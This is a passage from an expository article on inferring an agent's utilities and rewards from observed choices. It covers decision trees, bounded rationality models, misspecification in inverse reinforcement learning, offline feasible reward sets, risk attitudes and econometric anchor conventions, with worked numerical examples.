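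The observer could learn more by offering the agent a choice between a bet and a lottery. The bet gives the best outcome if the chance node after *a* leads toward N and the worst outcome otherwise. The lottery gives the best outcome with a known probability *r* and the worst outcome otherwise. Neither option can yield M, so *x* doesn't affect the choice. By varying *r*, the observer could find the value at which the agent switches from the bet to the lottery, which would be *q*. They could then use the agent's choice between *a* and *b* to learn about *x*.

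Even this method assumes that the agent values an outcome equally whichever way the chance event turns out. Without that assumption, the observer can't separate beliefs from utilities however many choices they see, because doubling an event's probability and halving the utility of every outcome that follows it leaves the event's contribution to expected utility unchanged.

For example, an ordinary agent might have *q* = 1/2 and an unusual one *q* = 3/4. The unusual agent cares two thirds as much as the ordinary one about any outcome if chance points toward N, and twice as much if it points the other way. Since 3/4 × 2/3 and 1/4 × 2 both equal 1/2, the two agents assign the same total value to every bet on the chance event. They also agree about every lottery that doesn't depend on it. Both would switch at *r* = 1/2 in the test above, so an observer would conclude that the unusual agent assigns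 N a probability of 1/2.

Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, excludes agents like this by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the event in which it occurs. The assumption is often reasonable, but an umbrella is worth more when it rains, and money may be worth less to someone who is seriously ill. The observer can sometimes describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "having an umbrella in the rain". But then the agent can't receive the same outcome in both kinds of weather, so the observer can no longer make the comparison that separated the agent's beliefs from its utilities.

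## What if the agent is not fully rational?

An observer who sees the agent pick *a* and lose early can narrow down *x* only by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Ideally, they would test this assumption against the agent's behaviour, but that requires already knowing a good deal about the decision problem and may also require watching many runs.

### Choices that contradict each other

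If no utility function fits everything the observer has seen, the feasible set is empty and the observer has evidence against the assumption. This can't happen after a single run through the example tree, because whatever the agent does, some values of *x* make its choices optimal.

Two runs can be enough to rule out every value of *x*. Suppose the agent picks *a* in both runs, then takes M at N in the first and flips the coin at N in the second. Taking M implies that *x* is at least 1/2, and flipping the coin implies that it is at most 1/2, so *x* would have to be exactly 1/2. But an agent with that value would have picked *b* at the root.

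An observer may need many runs to see such a contradiction, even if the agent chooses at random at both nodes. In any one run, a random agent has a 1/8 chance of reaching N and taking M, and a 1/8 chance of reaching N and flipping the coin. The observer has to see both, and the probability of this is about 3% after two runs and 53% after ten. Until the observer has seen both, some value of *x* fits everything the agent has done.

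These figures allow for ties. If the agent picks *a* in one run and *b* in another, the observer can explain both choices by setting *x* to 1/4 or 3/4, where the two options are equally good. For the same reason, runs that end before N never produce a contradiction, however many there are. An observer who ruled out ties would detect the random agent within two runs more than half the time, but would also wrongly judge a rational agent to be irrational if it was indifferent.

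Even an empty feasible set doesn't prove that the agent is irrational. The agent's *x* may have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 between the runs, or the observer may have the wrong tree.

Some researchers therefore look for the utility function that fits best, even if the fit is imperfect. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) does this for consumer purchases by combining revealed preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning. Its algorithm did better than the benchmark on simulated data, both with and without noise.

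### Any choices can come from backward induction

A choice function lists which option someone picks from every possible menu. *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2013) shows that an observer who doesn't know the tree could never find a choice function that contradicts backwards induction.

The agent in the earlier example picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. Suppose it picks the apple when all three are available. No strict ranking of the fruits explains these choices, but a two-player game does. The first player can take the apple or let the second player pick between the banana and the cherry. The first player likes the cherry best, then the apple, then the banana, while the second player prefers the banana to the cherry.

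With all three fruits available, the first player takes the apple, foreseeing that the second would pick the banana. Without the banana, the second player would have to pick the cherry, so the first player lets the second choose. Without the cherry, the first player takes the apple to avoid ending up with the banana. Without the apple, the second player picks the banana. The two players' combined choices produce the cycle even though each reasons perfectly by backward induction.

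Bossert and Sprumont prove that such a game exists for every choice function, however erratic. In one of their cases, an option loses to each of two others in a pair but is chosen when all three are available. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to players who may be indifferent between options, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to random choices.

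The theorem allows any finite tree and any number of players, each with their own preferences, and the same outcome can appear at the end of several branches. Contradictions become possible again under tighter restrictions. Bossert and Sprumont cite Ray and Zhou (2001), who fixed the tree and the players and found conditions that the choices must meet. Xu and Zhou (2007) allowed each outcome to appear only once, which also rules out some choice functions. For example, the option chosen from a menu of three must also be chosen over at least one of the other two when only that pair is available.

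The theorem doesn't apply to the example tree, because the observer knows the tree and assumes a single agent with one set of utilities. It would apply if the observer saw only final outcomes and the "agent" might be a committee, or a person who wants different things at different times. In that case, no choices could be evidence against backward induction.

### Maximisers, minimisers and fixed rules

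In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows the decision problem but doesn't know how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy (a full strategy). A rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward, while a biased planner produces a worse one.

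Even an observer who knows the agent's whole policy can't rule out any reward function, because the agent's planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, might produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent's full strategy is *a* with M at N. At least three kinds of agent would behave this way:

| Kind of agent | Utility of the best outcome | Utility of M | Utility of the worst outcome |
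|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 1 | 3/4 to 1 | 0 |
| Minimises expected utility | 0 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| Follows a fixed rule | Any | Any | Any |

The minimiser's utilities are the maximiser's subtracted from 1. Minimising one set is the same as maximising the other, so the two agents would make the same choices in every tree. Observing more choices therefore can't show which of the two the agent is.

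This matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent, though not to someone who only wants to predict it. A helper who took the agent for a maximiser would try to bring about the best outcome, while one who took it for a minimiser with the utilities in the table would try to bring about the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the helper does, the helper's loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

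One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. No such program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than the policy:

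- The planner always follows the observed policy, and every reward is zero.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are the negatives of those above.

A more sensible explanation would also have to describe the agent's biases. In one experiment, getting people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes information that isn't in the policy, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. Even if that preference led the observer to a sensible explanation,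 reversing both the planner and the rewards would give a different explanation that is almost as short.

They prove that the three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, since nobody has formally defined "sensible". They support the conjecture with evidence that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

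A fixed rule need not become much longer than a utility function as the observer sees the agent in more trees, because the shortest way to write the rule may be "do whatever maximises this function". An agent could carry out that calculation without wanting the result.

### Evidence that behaviour can't provide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

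The observer of the example tree made such an assumption by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. A minimiser on this scale could choose *a* with M at N for any *x* from 0 to 1/2. But it would also choose the worst outcome over the best, so the observer could detect it by offering just those two. Without the assumption about which outcome is better, the observer could not tell from this choice whether the agent was a minimiser.

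The observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting as confidently as if he had it. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests he has the better hand.

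If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she matches his bet when that chance is high or when it is low. That would require knowing what each part of the program represents, which is hard with software and much harder with a brain. The observer could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour would again depend on assumptions about what people are like.

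Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward function in two separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most researchers instead choose in advance a planner that can make certain kinds of mistakes.

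### Allowing for random mistakes

The simplest planner that is not fully rational usually does what is best for the agent but sometimes deviates at random. According to LessWrong's entry on utility extraction, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) were the first to describe algorithms that can deal with inconsistent behaviour. Both algorithms can learn from inconsistent choices by treating them as random deviations from a "true" utility function. From such choices, methods that require consistency can extract only trivial utility functions, like the constant one.

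Suppose an agent's *x* averages 0.6 but takes a new random value between 0.3 and 0.9 before each decision, and the agent always expects its current tastes to last. It picks *a* when *x* is above 0.75, which is a quarter of the time. At N, it takes M two thirds of the time. This agent will eventually produce the contradiction described above. But an observer who knows that *x* is spread evenly over some range can use the two frequencies to work out the average of *x* and the width of its range.

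A more common approach makes better options more likely without making them certain. If *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*) are the values of the two options at the root, the probability that the agent picks *a* might be

1 / (1 + exp(−16 × [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)])).

This is a logistic function, and the model is known as Boltzmann rationality. The agent would choose at random if the coefficient were 0 instead of 16, and would almost always pick the better option if it were very large. Here the agent makes mistakes only at the root, so the value of N is still max(*x*, 1/2).

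| *x* | *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) | Probability of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1/16 | 0.73 |
| 1/8 or 7/8 | 1/32 | 0.62 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | −1/16 | 0.27 |

After seeing *a*, the observer can no longer exclude values of *x* between 1/4 and 3/4. With a uniform prior, the probability that *x* is in this range falls from 50% to 38%. If the agent were perfectly rational, the probability would fall to zero.

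In return, the observer can now learn from repeated runs that end in an early loss. For example, seeing *a* five times in a row reduces the probability of the middle range to 9%. In the long run, the observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes than from one that doesn't. If the agent picks *a* 62% of the time, *x* must be close to 1/8 or 7/8, whereas perfectly rational choices of *a* would fit any value in the outer quarters.

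But this extra precision depends on knowing the coefficient. If it could be any positive number, a frequency of 62% shows only that *a* is better than *b*, which again puts *x* somewhere in the outer quarters.

Another version of the model allows for randomness at later nodes too, and gives the agent a small bonus for having several good options there. With the same coefficient and *x* = 1/2, N is then worth about 0.54 instead of 0.5, and the probability of *a* rises from 0.27 to 0.34. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that AI researchers and econometricians both use this version. Even if they know every choice probability, they have to add a convention, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every situation, to get a single reward function.

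### How people infer preferences

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people use a model like this when they watch others choose. In their model, the chooser picks options with logistic probabilities, and the observer works backward from each choice to the chooser's likely utilities.

In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. Half the students saw choices between sweets. The other half saw choices between electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. In the sweets version, choosing a bag with only sweet X over four other single sweets is strong evidence of liking X. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would make that choice.

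The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tried a rule based only on how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best, and not on how likely it would be otherwise. Its correlations with the students' rankings were −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks.

They then compared the model with a weighted checklist of ten features, such as how many items the chooser turned down. The checklist couldn't match the model for sweets even with all ten features, but it beat the model for shocks with only two. More than half of the students in the shock group followed a pattern that a single feature could predict better than the model could, so the model probably doesn't describe how everyone thinks about unpleasant options.

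The second experiment, which revisited a 1974 study by Newtson, had 160 online participants, 20 in each of eight conditions. In one condition, the first person picks a bag with only sweet X over two other bags with one sweet each. The second person picks a bag with X and another sweet over two other bags with two sweets each. Earlier theories gave no clear answer about who likes X more, because the first person chose fewer sweets besides X but the second gave up more sweets to get it. The model predicts that the first person likes X more, and participants on average judged the same.

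Jern and colleagues' third experiment is the most relevant to the rationality assumption. They showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always maximised utility. In two of the pairs, one person made a choice once and the other made the same choice several times. In all eight pairs, participants on average thought one side was stronger evidence of a preference for X, as the logistic model predicts.

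These experiments show that people expect one another to pursue, imperfectly, what they like. They don't show that the inferences people draw from this assumption are correct. The choices also involved no chance events or later decisions, so the experiments don't show what people would infer about an unvisited branch.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but systematic ones accumulate. Suppose an agent has *x* = 0.9 but doesn't look far enough ahead to see the options at N. It always picks *b* because it sees nothing good behind *a*. An observer who uses the logistic model with coefficient 16 will find that ten choices of *b* are about 1,400 times as likely if *x* is 1/2 as if it is 0.9.

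*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds particular biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this line of work as using Bayesian inference to learn a person's preferences and biases together. The biases include short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people especially impatient about the near future.

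For example, a person might divide the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She then prefers £10 today (worth 10) to £15 tomorrow (worth 7.5), but prefers £15 in 31 days (worth 0.47) to £10 in 30 days (worth 0.32). No constant daily discount rate fits both choices. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake, even though she would make the same choices every time.

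Other models start from the limits on what an agent can work out. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar describe a general framework for learning such limits from behaviour, including biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment. One simple way to represent limited effort is to give the agent a habit that takes effort to override. Suppose its habit is to pick *b* 80% of the time, and its odds of picking *a* are the habit's odds multiplied by the odds from the logistic rule. At *x* = 1, the agent then picks *a* only 40% of the time, although *a* is better. An observer who didn't know about the habit would wrongly conclude that *x* was probably in the middle.

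People may also make more mistakes about some things than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a person's reliability separately for each feature of a task. If a person seems to have neglected a feature while showing a robot what to do, the robot treats the demonstration as weak evidence about how much that feature matters, and asks for another that focuses on it.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who may fail to notice part of the road. It compares its method with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited attention, so the researchers let the standard method add a reward for driving over ice. With this reward, the standard method could fit the driving data even if the driver simply hadn't noticed the ice.

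A rational agent can look irrational when the observer's records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical data may omit something the doctor could see. They look for the smallest changes to the records that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible alternative explanation to irrationality.

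The agent may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling imperfect choices assume that the agent's policy doesn't change over time. If an agent picks *b* in its first five runs and *a* in the next five, such a method would estimate that the two options are about equally good. But the agent might have switched because it learned how good *a* is, in which case its later choices would be better evidence of its utilities.

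### Using the wrong model

No planner that researchers write down will match a real person exactly, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but the wrong model of the agent. They call the model robust to an error if the observer still infers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter test requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

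The assumption of perfect rationality is provably not robust to any error. In the example tree, if an agent with *x* = 0.8 picks *a* many times but picks *b* once by mistake, the only values of *x* that fit its choices are 1/4 and 3/4, and both are wrong.

Boltzmann rationality does better. It passes the first test as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Suppose the agent with *x* = 0.8 makes the better choice 90% of the time at both nodes, however much is at stake. An observer who fits the logistic model with coefficient 16 at both nodes will estimate *x* at about 0.99. The estimate is too high, but it still leads to the right strategy, *a* with M at N. In another tree, it could lead to the wrong one. If the agent could choose between M and a 90% chance of the best outcome, the gamble would be better for it, but the observer would recommend M.

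Boltzmann rationality still passes the stricter test if its coefficient is wrong, but not if anything else is. None of the standard models passes even the first test if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong discount rate (how much less the agent values later rewards). Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

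These theorems require an exact match, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one, using a distance that is zero only when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

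That shows what can happen, but not how common it is. In the example tree, suppose the agent values anything it gets after N at 95% of its normal value because it comes later, and the observer doesn't know this. The agent picks *a* if *x* is at most 0.2 or at least about 0.83, while the observer assumes limits of 0.25 and 0.75. The error is modest because *x* is the only unknown and there are only two decisions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of the agent was wrong, but smaller errors as the model became more accurate.

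*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, shows that an observer can learn a useful reward function from an expert who acts on one close to the true one. With enough data, acting on the learned reward function works about as well in new environments as the expert would. A wrong assumption about how random the expert's choices are only multiplies all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change which actions are best. The result doesn't cover experts who never choose randomly, because the method needs some randomness to identify the reward.

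In the example tree, a wrong coefficient causes more serious errors because the observer has already fixed the scale. If the true coefficient is 32, an agent with *x* = 13/16 picks *a* 62% of the time. An observer who looks only at the root and assumes a coefficient of 16 will conclude that *x* is either 7/8 or 1/8.

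## What changes in long decision problems with many states?

A bus company decides every month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. A decision tree for ten years of these choices would need about 10³⁶ decision nodes, because each choice doubles the number of possible histories. But the company probably doesn't care about most of that history. If all that matters is whether the engine is new or worn, the company faces only two possible situations in each of 120 months, so its strategy is a list of 240 choices.

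A Markov decision process describes a problem in this more compact way. It consists of:

- states, such as "new" and "worn", one of which is the starting state;
- actions, such as "keep" and "replace";
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state;
- a reward for each action in each state, which may vary from step to step;
- a horizon *H*, the number of steps before the process ends.

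The agent maximises its expected total reward. Its policy specifies an action for each state at each step. Backward induction works as it does in a tree, except that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of continuing from the next state.

The example tree is a small process of this kind, in which the root and N are states and every reward before the last step is zero. According to Lazzati and Metelli, decision trees are simpler because they have no intermediate rewards.

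Merging histories helps the observer. If they see the company replace a worn engine in March, they know what it would do with a worn engine that March after any other history. This assumes that the agent looks only ahead, as Hammond's separability condition requires. But there are also more unknowns. The bus problem can have 480 different rewards, one for each action in each state in each month.

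### Which rewards fit the agent's behaviour?

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the agent's policy is optimal. Metelli and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2021, required the policy to be optimal in every state, including those the agent never reaches. An observer with only records of the agent's behaviour can't check this, because a state missing from the records is an unvisited branch of the decision tree.

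*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the policy earn the highest possible expected reward from the start. It proves that a policy does so exactly when, in every state it visits, the agent's action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent would do in the states it never reaches.

If the agent picks *b* in the example tree, and so never reaches N, this condition gives the same range as the union over completions, 1/4 to 3/4. Under the 2021 definition, the observer would also need to know the choice at N, which would narrow the range to either 1/4 to 1/2 or 1/2 to 3/4, depending on that choice.

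The feasible set can't split in two under the new definition, because a state counts as visited if the agent's policy reaches it with positive probability. For an agent that picks *a*, N is therefore a visited state even if a particular run ends before it gets there. The observer just needs more runs. To have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of seeing a state that the agent reaches with probability *ρ*, they need

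ln(1/*δ*) / ln(1/(1 − *ρ*))

runs. For N, with *ρ* = 1/2, five runs are enough for 95% confidence. For a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand runs, the observer needs 2,995. This is realistic for buses but not for the woman who joined a start-up, since she may make that decision only once.

Rewards for individual actions also allow absurd explanations like Armstrong and Mindermann's. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a penalty for doing anything other than what the agent did fits any behaviour. The example tree rules out such a penalty because its utilities belong to final outcomes, and both *a* and *b* can lead to the same outcomes.

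### Not knowing where the other options lead

So far, the observer has known all the transition probabilities. In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has to estimate them from a fixed set of records, without running experiments or asking the agent anything. If an action never appears in the records, the observer doesn't know where it leads.

Lazzati and colleagues assume that the observer has one set of records from the agent, whom they call the expert, and another from a "behavioural policy", which might be other people acting in the same environment and trying more of the options. Even with unlimited records, the observer can learn the transition probabilities only for actions that occur in them. Many transition models may therefore fit the records, and each has its own feasible set.

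Lazzati and colleagues use these models to define two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards feasible under every model that agrees with the records, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the records.

Suppose the observer sees the agent pick *b* and knows that *a* leads either to N or to the worst outcome, but doesn't know how often it leads to each.

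| What the observer knows about *a* | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how often it leads to N | Empty | 0 to 1 |
| It leads to N between 45% and 55% of the time | 0.35 to 0.625 | 0.15 to 0.9375 |
| It leads to N exactly 50% of the time | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An observer with no information about *a* learns nothing about *x* from seeing the agent reject *a*. A standard statistical bound requires 738 trials of *a* by other people to estimate the probability of reaching N to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

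The simpler of two algorithms, IRLO, treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities. If 54 of 100 trials of *a* led to N, IRLO would put the upper limit for *x* at about 0.65 and wrongly exclude 0.7. The other algorithm, PIRLO, adds a margin of error to each estimate. It includes a reward function in the inner set only if the function is feasible for all probabilities within the margins, and keeps it in the outer set if it might be feasible for some of them. With high probability, the inner set contains only feasible reward functions and the outer set contains all of them.

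Lazzati and colleagues call this pessimism. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the term means not assuming that options are good when the data barely cover them. Here the observer is pessimistic about their own knowledge. The exact test leads to a hard optimisation problem, so PIRLO uses a relaxation. For the inner set, it compares the lowest possible value of the agent's action with the highest possible value of each alternative, and it does the reverse for the outer set. These two values may come from different transition models, so the inner set may be smaller than necessary and the outer set larger, but both guarantees still hold.

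Both algorithms can test in polynomial time whether a given reward function belongs to the sets. This is consistent with the earlier hardness results, which concern finding a utility function that fits. Even in a decision tree, the observer can quickly test a single candidate by backward induction.

### How much data the observer needs

Lazzati and colleagues measure the error in a set by how far a reward function in the true set can be from the nearest one in the estimated set, or vice versa. To keep this distance below *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*, IRLO needs a number of behavioural runs of the order of

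*H*³ × *Z* × ln(1/*δ*) × (ln(1/*δ*) + *S*) / *ε*²

where *Z* is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy covers, and *S* is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. There is also a separate term for the number of runs needed to see every combination at least once.

Halving *ε* quadruples the number of runs required. PIRLO's requirement has an additional term that grows with *H*⁶, so doubling the horizon can multiply that term by 64. The term also grows as the behavioural policy becomes less likely to take some step that the agent takes. These are upper limits on the runs the algorithms need. Lazzati and colleagues didn't prove lower limits, so a better algorithm might need far fewer.

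The number of runs the observer needs from the agent doesn't depend on *ε*, because the observer only has to see what the agent does in each state it visits. But records of the agent alone are not enough for useful conclusions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with only these records, every reward function in the inner set gives the agent's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative.

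For example, suppose a student always studies instead of going to the cinema. She might prefer the cinema but study for the sake of a later career. An observer who knows nothing about where going to the cinema leads can't rule out that it leads to the same career. In that case, studying would be optimal only if she enjoyed it at least as much as the cinema. The observer therefore can't be certain of any explanation in which she gives up something now for a later benefit. If the observer knew that the cinema led somewhere else, some such explanations would enter the inner set.

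### Grading the explanations

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) give each reward function a number instead of classifying it as feasible or infeasible. The number is the agent's shortfall, which is the highest expected reward available minus the expected reward of what the agent did. A feasible reward function has a shortfall of zero.

If the agent picks *b*, *x* = 0.8 and *x* = 1 are both infeasible. But *b* falls short of the best choice by only 0.0125 if *x* = 0.8, compared with 0.0625 if *x* = 1. An observer who allows for a shortfall of up to 0.0125 would accept any *x* from 0.2 to 0.8. Allowing for a shortfall makes it possible to handle agents known to be somewhat suboptimal, which the 2024 algorithms could not do.

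Grading also helps in very large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that an observer can't efficiently learn the whole feasible set when there are very many states, even if a few known features determine all the rewards and transitions. In such problems, an observer who can explore the environment can still measure the shortfall of one proposed reward function, and the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

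For offline records, the method calculates the best and worst shortfall over all transition models that agree with the data. If *a* leads to N between 45% and 55% of the time, an agent with *x* = 0.8 that picks *b* has a shortfall between 0 and 0.0525. The bound on the number of runs grows with *H*⁴ instead of *H*⁶, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new bound covers the error in the shortfall, while the earlier one covers the distance between sets. The offline method doesn't yet extend to problems with very many states.

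A small shortfall is meaningful only on a fixed scale. Halving all rewards also halves the shortfall, so a reward function with values close to zero fits almost any behaviour well. The example tree avoids this problem because the utilities of the best and worst outcomes are fixed at 1 and 0.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines records from several suboptimal agents. The set of feasible reward functions shrinks as more agents contribute, and an offline version works in larger environments. The method chooses among the remaining reward functions by penalizing actions that no agent took in a given state. This gives a definite answer about unvisited branches, but it assumes that agents avoid an option because it is bad. If all the agents picked *b* because they didn't know that M was available at N, the penalty would treat their ignorance as evidence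 against *a*.

### Learning an agent's attitude to risk

An agent that maximises expected total reward is indifferent to risk in that total. Lazzati and Metelli instead model an agent that maximises the expected utility of its total reward. The observer knows the rewards, for example amounts of money, and wants to learn the agent's utility function over totals. A total therefore has the same role as an outcome in a decision tree, which is why they cite Chajewska and colleagues' 2001 method as a forerunner.

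Suppose the three outcomes in the example tree are €1,000, €500 and nothing. Then *x* measures the agent's attitude to risk. It is 1/2 for an agent that is indifferent to risk, higher for one that dislikes risk and lower for one that likes it. If the agent picks *a* and loses early, the observer can conclude that the agent either strongly likes or strongly dislikes risk. A model that equates utility with money can't explain the choice.

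In this model, the agent's choices may depend on its past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli consider a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble after earning €1,000. If the state includes the agent's earnings so far, the agent can again choose without considering any other part of its past. But the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon, so their algorithms round the rewards to a grid.

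One algorithm, CATY-UL, calculates the shortfall of a proposed utility function and accepts it if the shortfall is small enough. The other, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a function that fits:

1. Start with any increasing utility function and find the best policy for it.
2. Compare how often this policy and the agent's own policy reach each total.
3. Lower the utility of totals that the calculated policy reaches more often than the agent does, and raise the utility of those it reaches less often.
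4. Replace the result with the nearest function that increases with money and is nowhere too steep, then repeat.

The observer can estimate the agent's whole distribution of earnings, so the search avoids the exponential number of cases that came from branches the agent missed by chance. The shortfall is then the maximum of several linear functions minus another linear function, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. At the end, the algorithm averages the functions it has tried.

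To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game with four levels, which paid €0, €30, €100 and €500. At each step, a player could stay at their level and collect its payment, collect twice as much with a 1/5 chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a 1/3 chance of moving up. Players could not drop below the lowest level or climb above the highest. Ten of the 15 would sometimes choose differently at the same level and step depending on how much they had already earned.

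The researchers then compared four utility functions by the share of the best possible expected utility that each participant's choices would lose:

| Utility function | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Square root of earnings (dislikes risk) | 13% |
| The participant's own, from separate questions about gambles | 22% |
| Earnings (indifferent to risk) | 28% |
| Square of earnings (likes risk) | 45% |

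Surprisingly, one function for everybody did better on average than functions based on people's own answers. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over several steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Participant 10 was an exception, with a loss of 2% under their own function and 25% under the square root. For participants 4 and 11, all four functions gave a loss of at most 1%, so their choices gave almost no information about their attitude to risk. The questions were hypothetical and there were few participants, so the experiment is stronger evidence for including past earnings in the model than for any particular utility function.

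### What econometricians fix in advance

Econometricians' dynamic discrete choice models usually assume logistic choice probabilities, as in the Boltzmann model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) gave the standard result on what can be inferred from these probabilities. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents it, the observer chooses one "anchor" action in each state and fixes its reward at zero. The choice probabilities, transition probabilities and discount factor then determine all the other rewards.

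In the bus problem, let "replace" be the anchor, and suppose the company replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones each month. It values a reward next month at 0.9 times the same reward this month. For simplicity, the problem now continues indefinitely, and the engine is always worn the month after it is kept and new the month after it is replaced.

In the logistic model, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the value of the action minus the continuation value of the state. Since replacing has no reward of its own, its value is 0.9 times the continuation value of having a new engine next month. For a new engine, with continuation value *V*(new), this gives

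ln 0.1 = 0.9 × *V*(new) − *V*(new),

so *V*(new) is about 23.03. The same calculation gives 21.42 for a worn engine. The observer can then work out the rewards for keeping an engine, which are 3.65 if it is new and 1.45 if it is worn.

But another observer might assume that replacing a worn engine has a reward of −2, because it is a harder job, and would then infer rewards of 5.45 for keeping a new engine and 1.25 for keeping a worn one. Both sets of rewards produce exactly the observed probabilities. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) therefore treats the anchor's value as arbitrary if the aim is only to find some reward function that fits the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* allows other conventions, such as making each state's rewards add up to zero.

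In theory, unvisited branches are less of a problem here because a logistic agent takes every action with positive probability. Finite records may still miss some actions. If the company's records contain no replacement of a new engine, the estimated probability of replacing one is zero. Its logarithm is minus infinity, so the calculation fails. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recommends choosing an anchor that is common in the data. Its bound on the reward error also grows with 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. This is 10 for *γ* = 0.9 and 100 for *γ* = 0.99, so poor coverage matters more when the agent cares about the distant future.

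### Predicting choices without knowing the utilities

An observer may not need to know the agent's utilities if every function that fits leads to the same prediction. In the bus problem, suppose a government offers a subsidy of 1 for replacing a worn engine, or a manufacturer improves new engines so that a kept one wears out only half the time. The two observers would predict:

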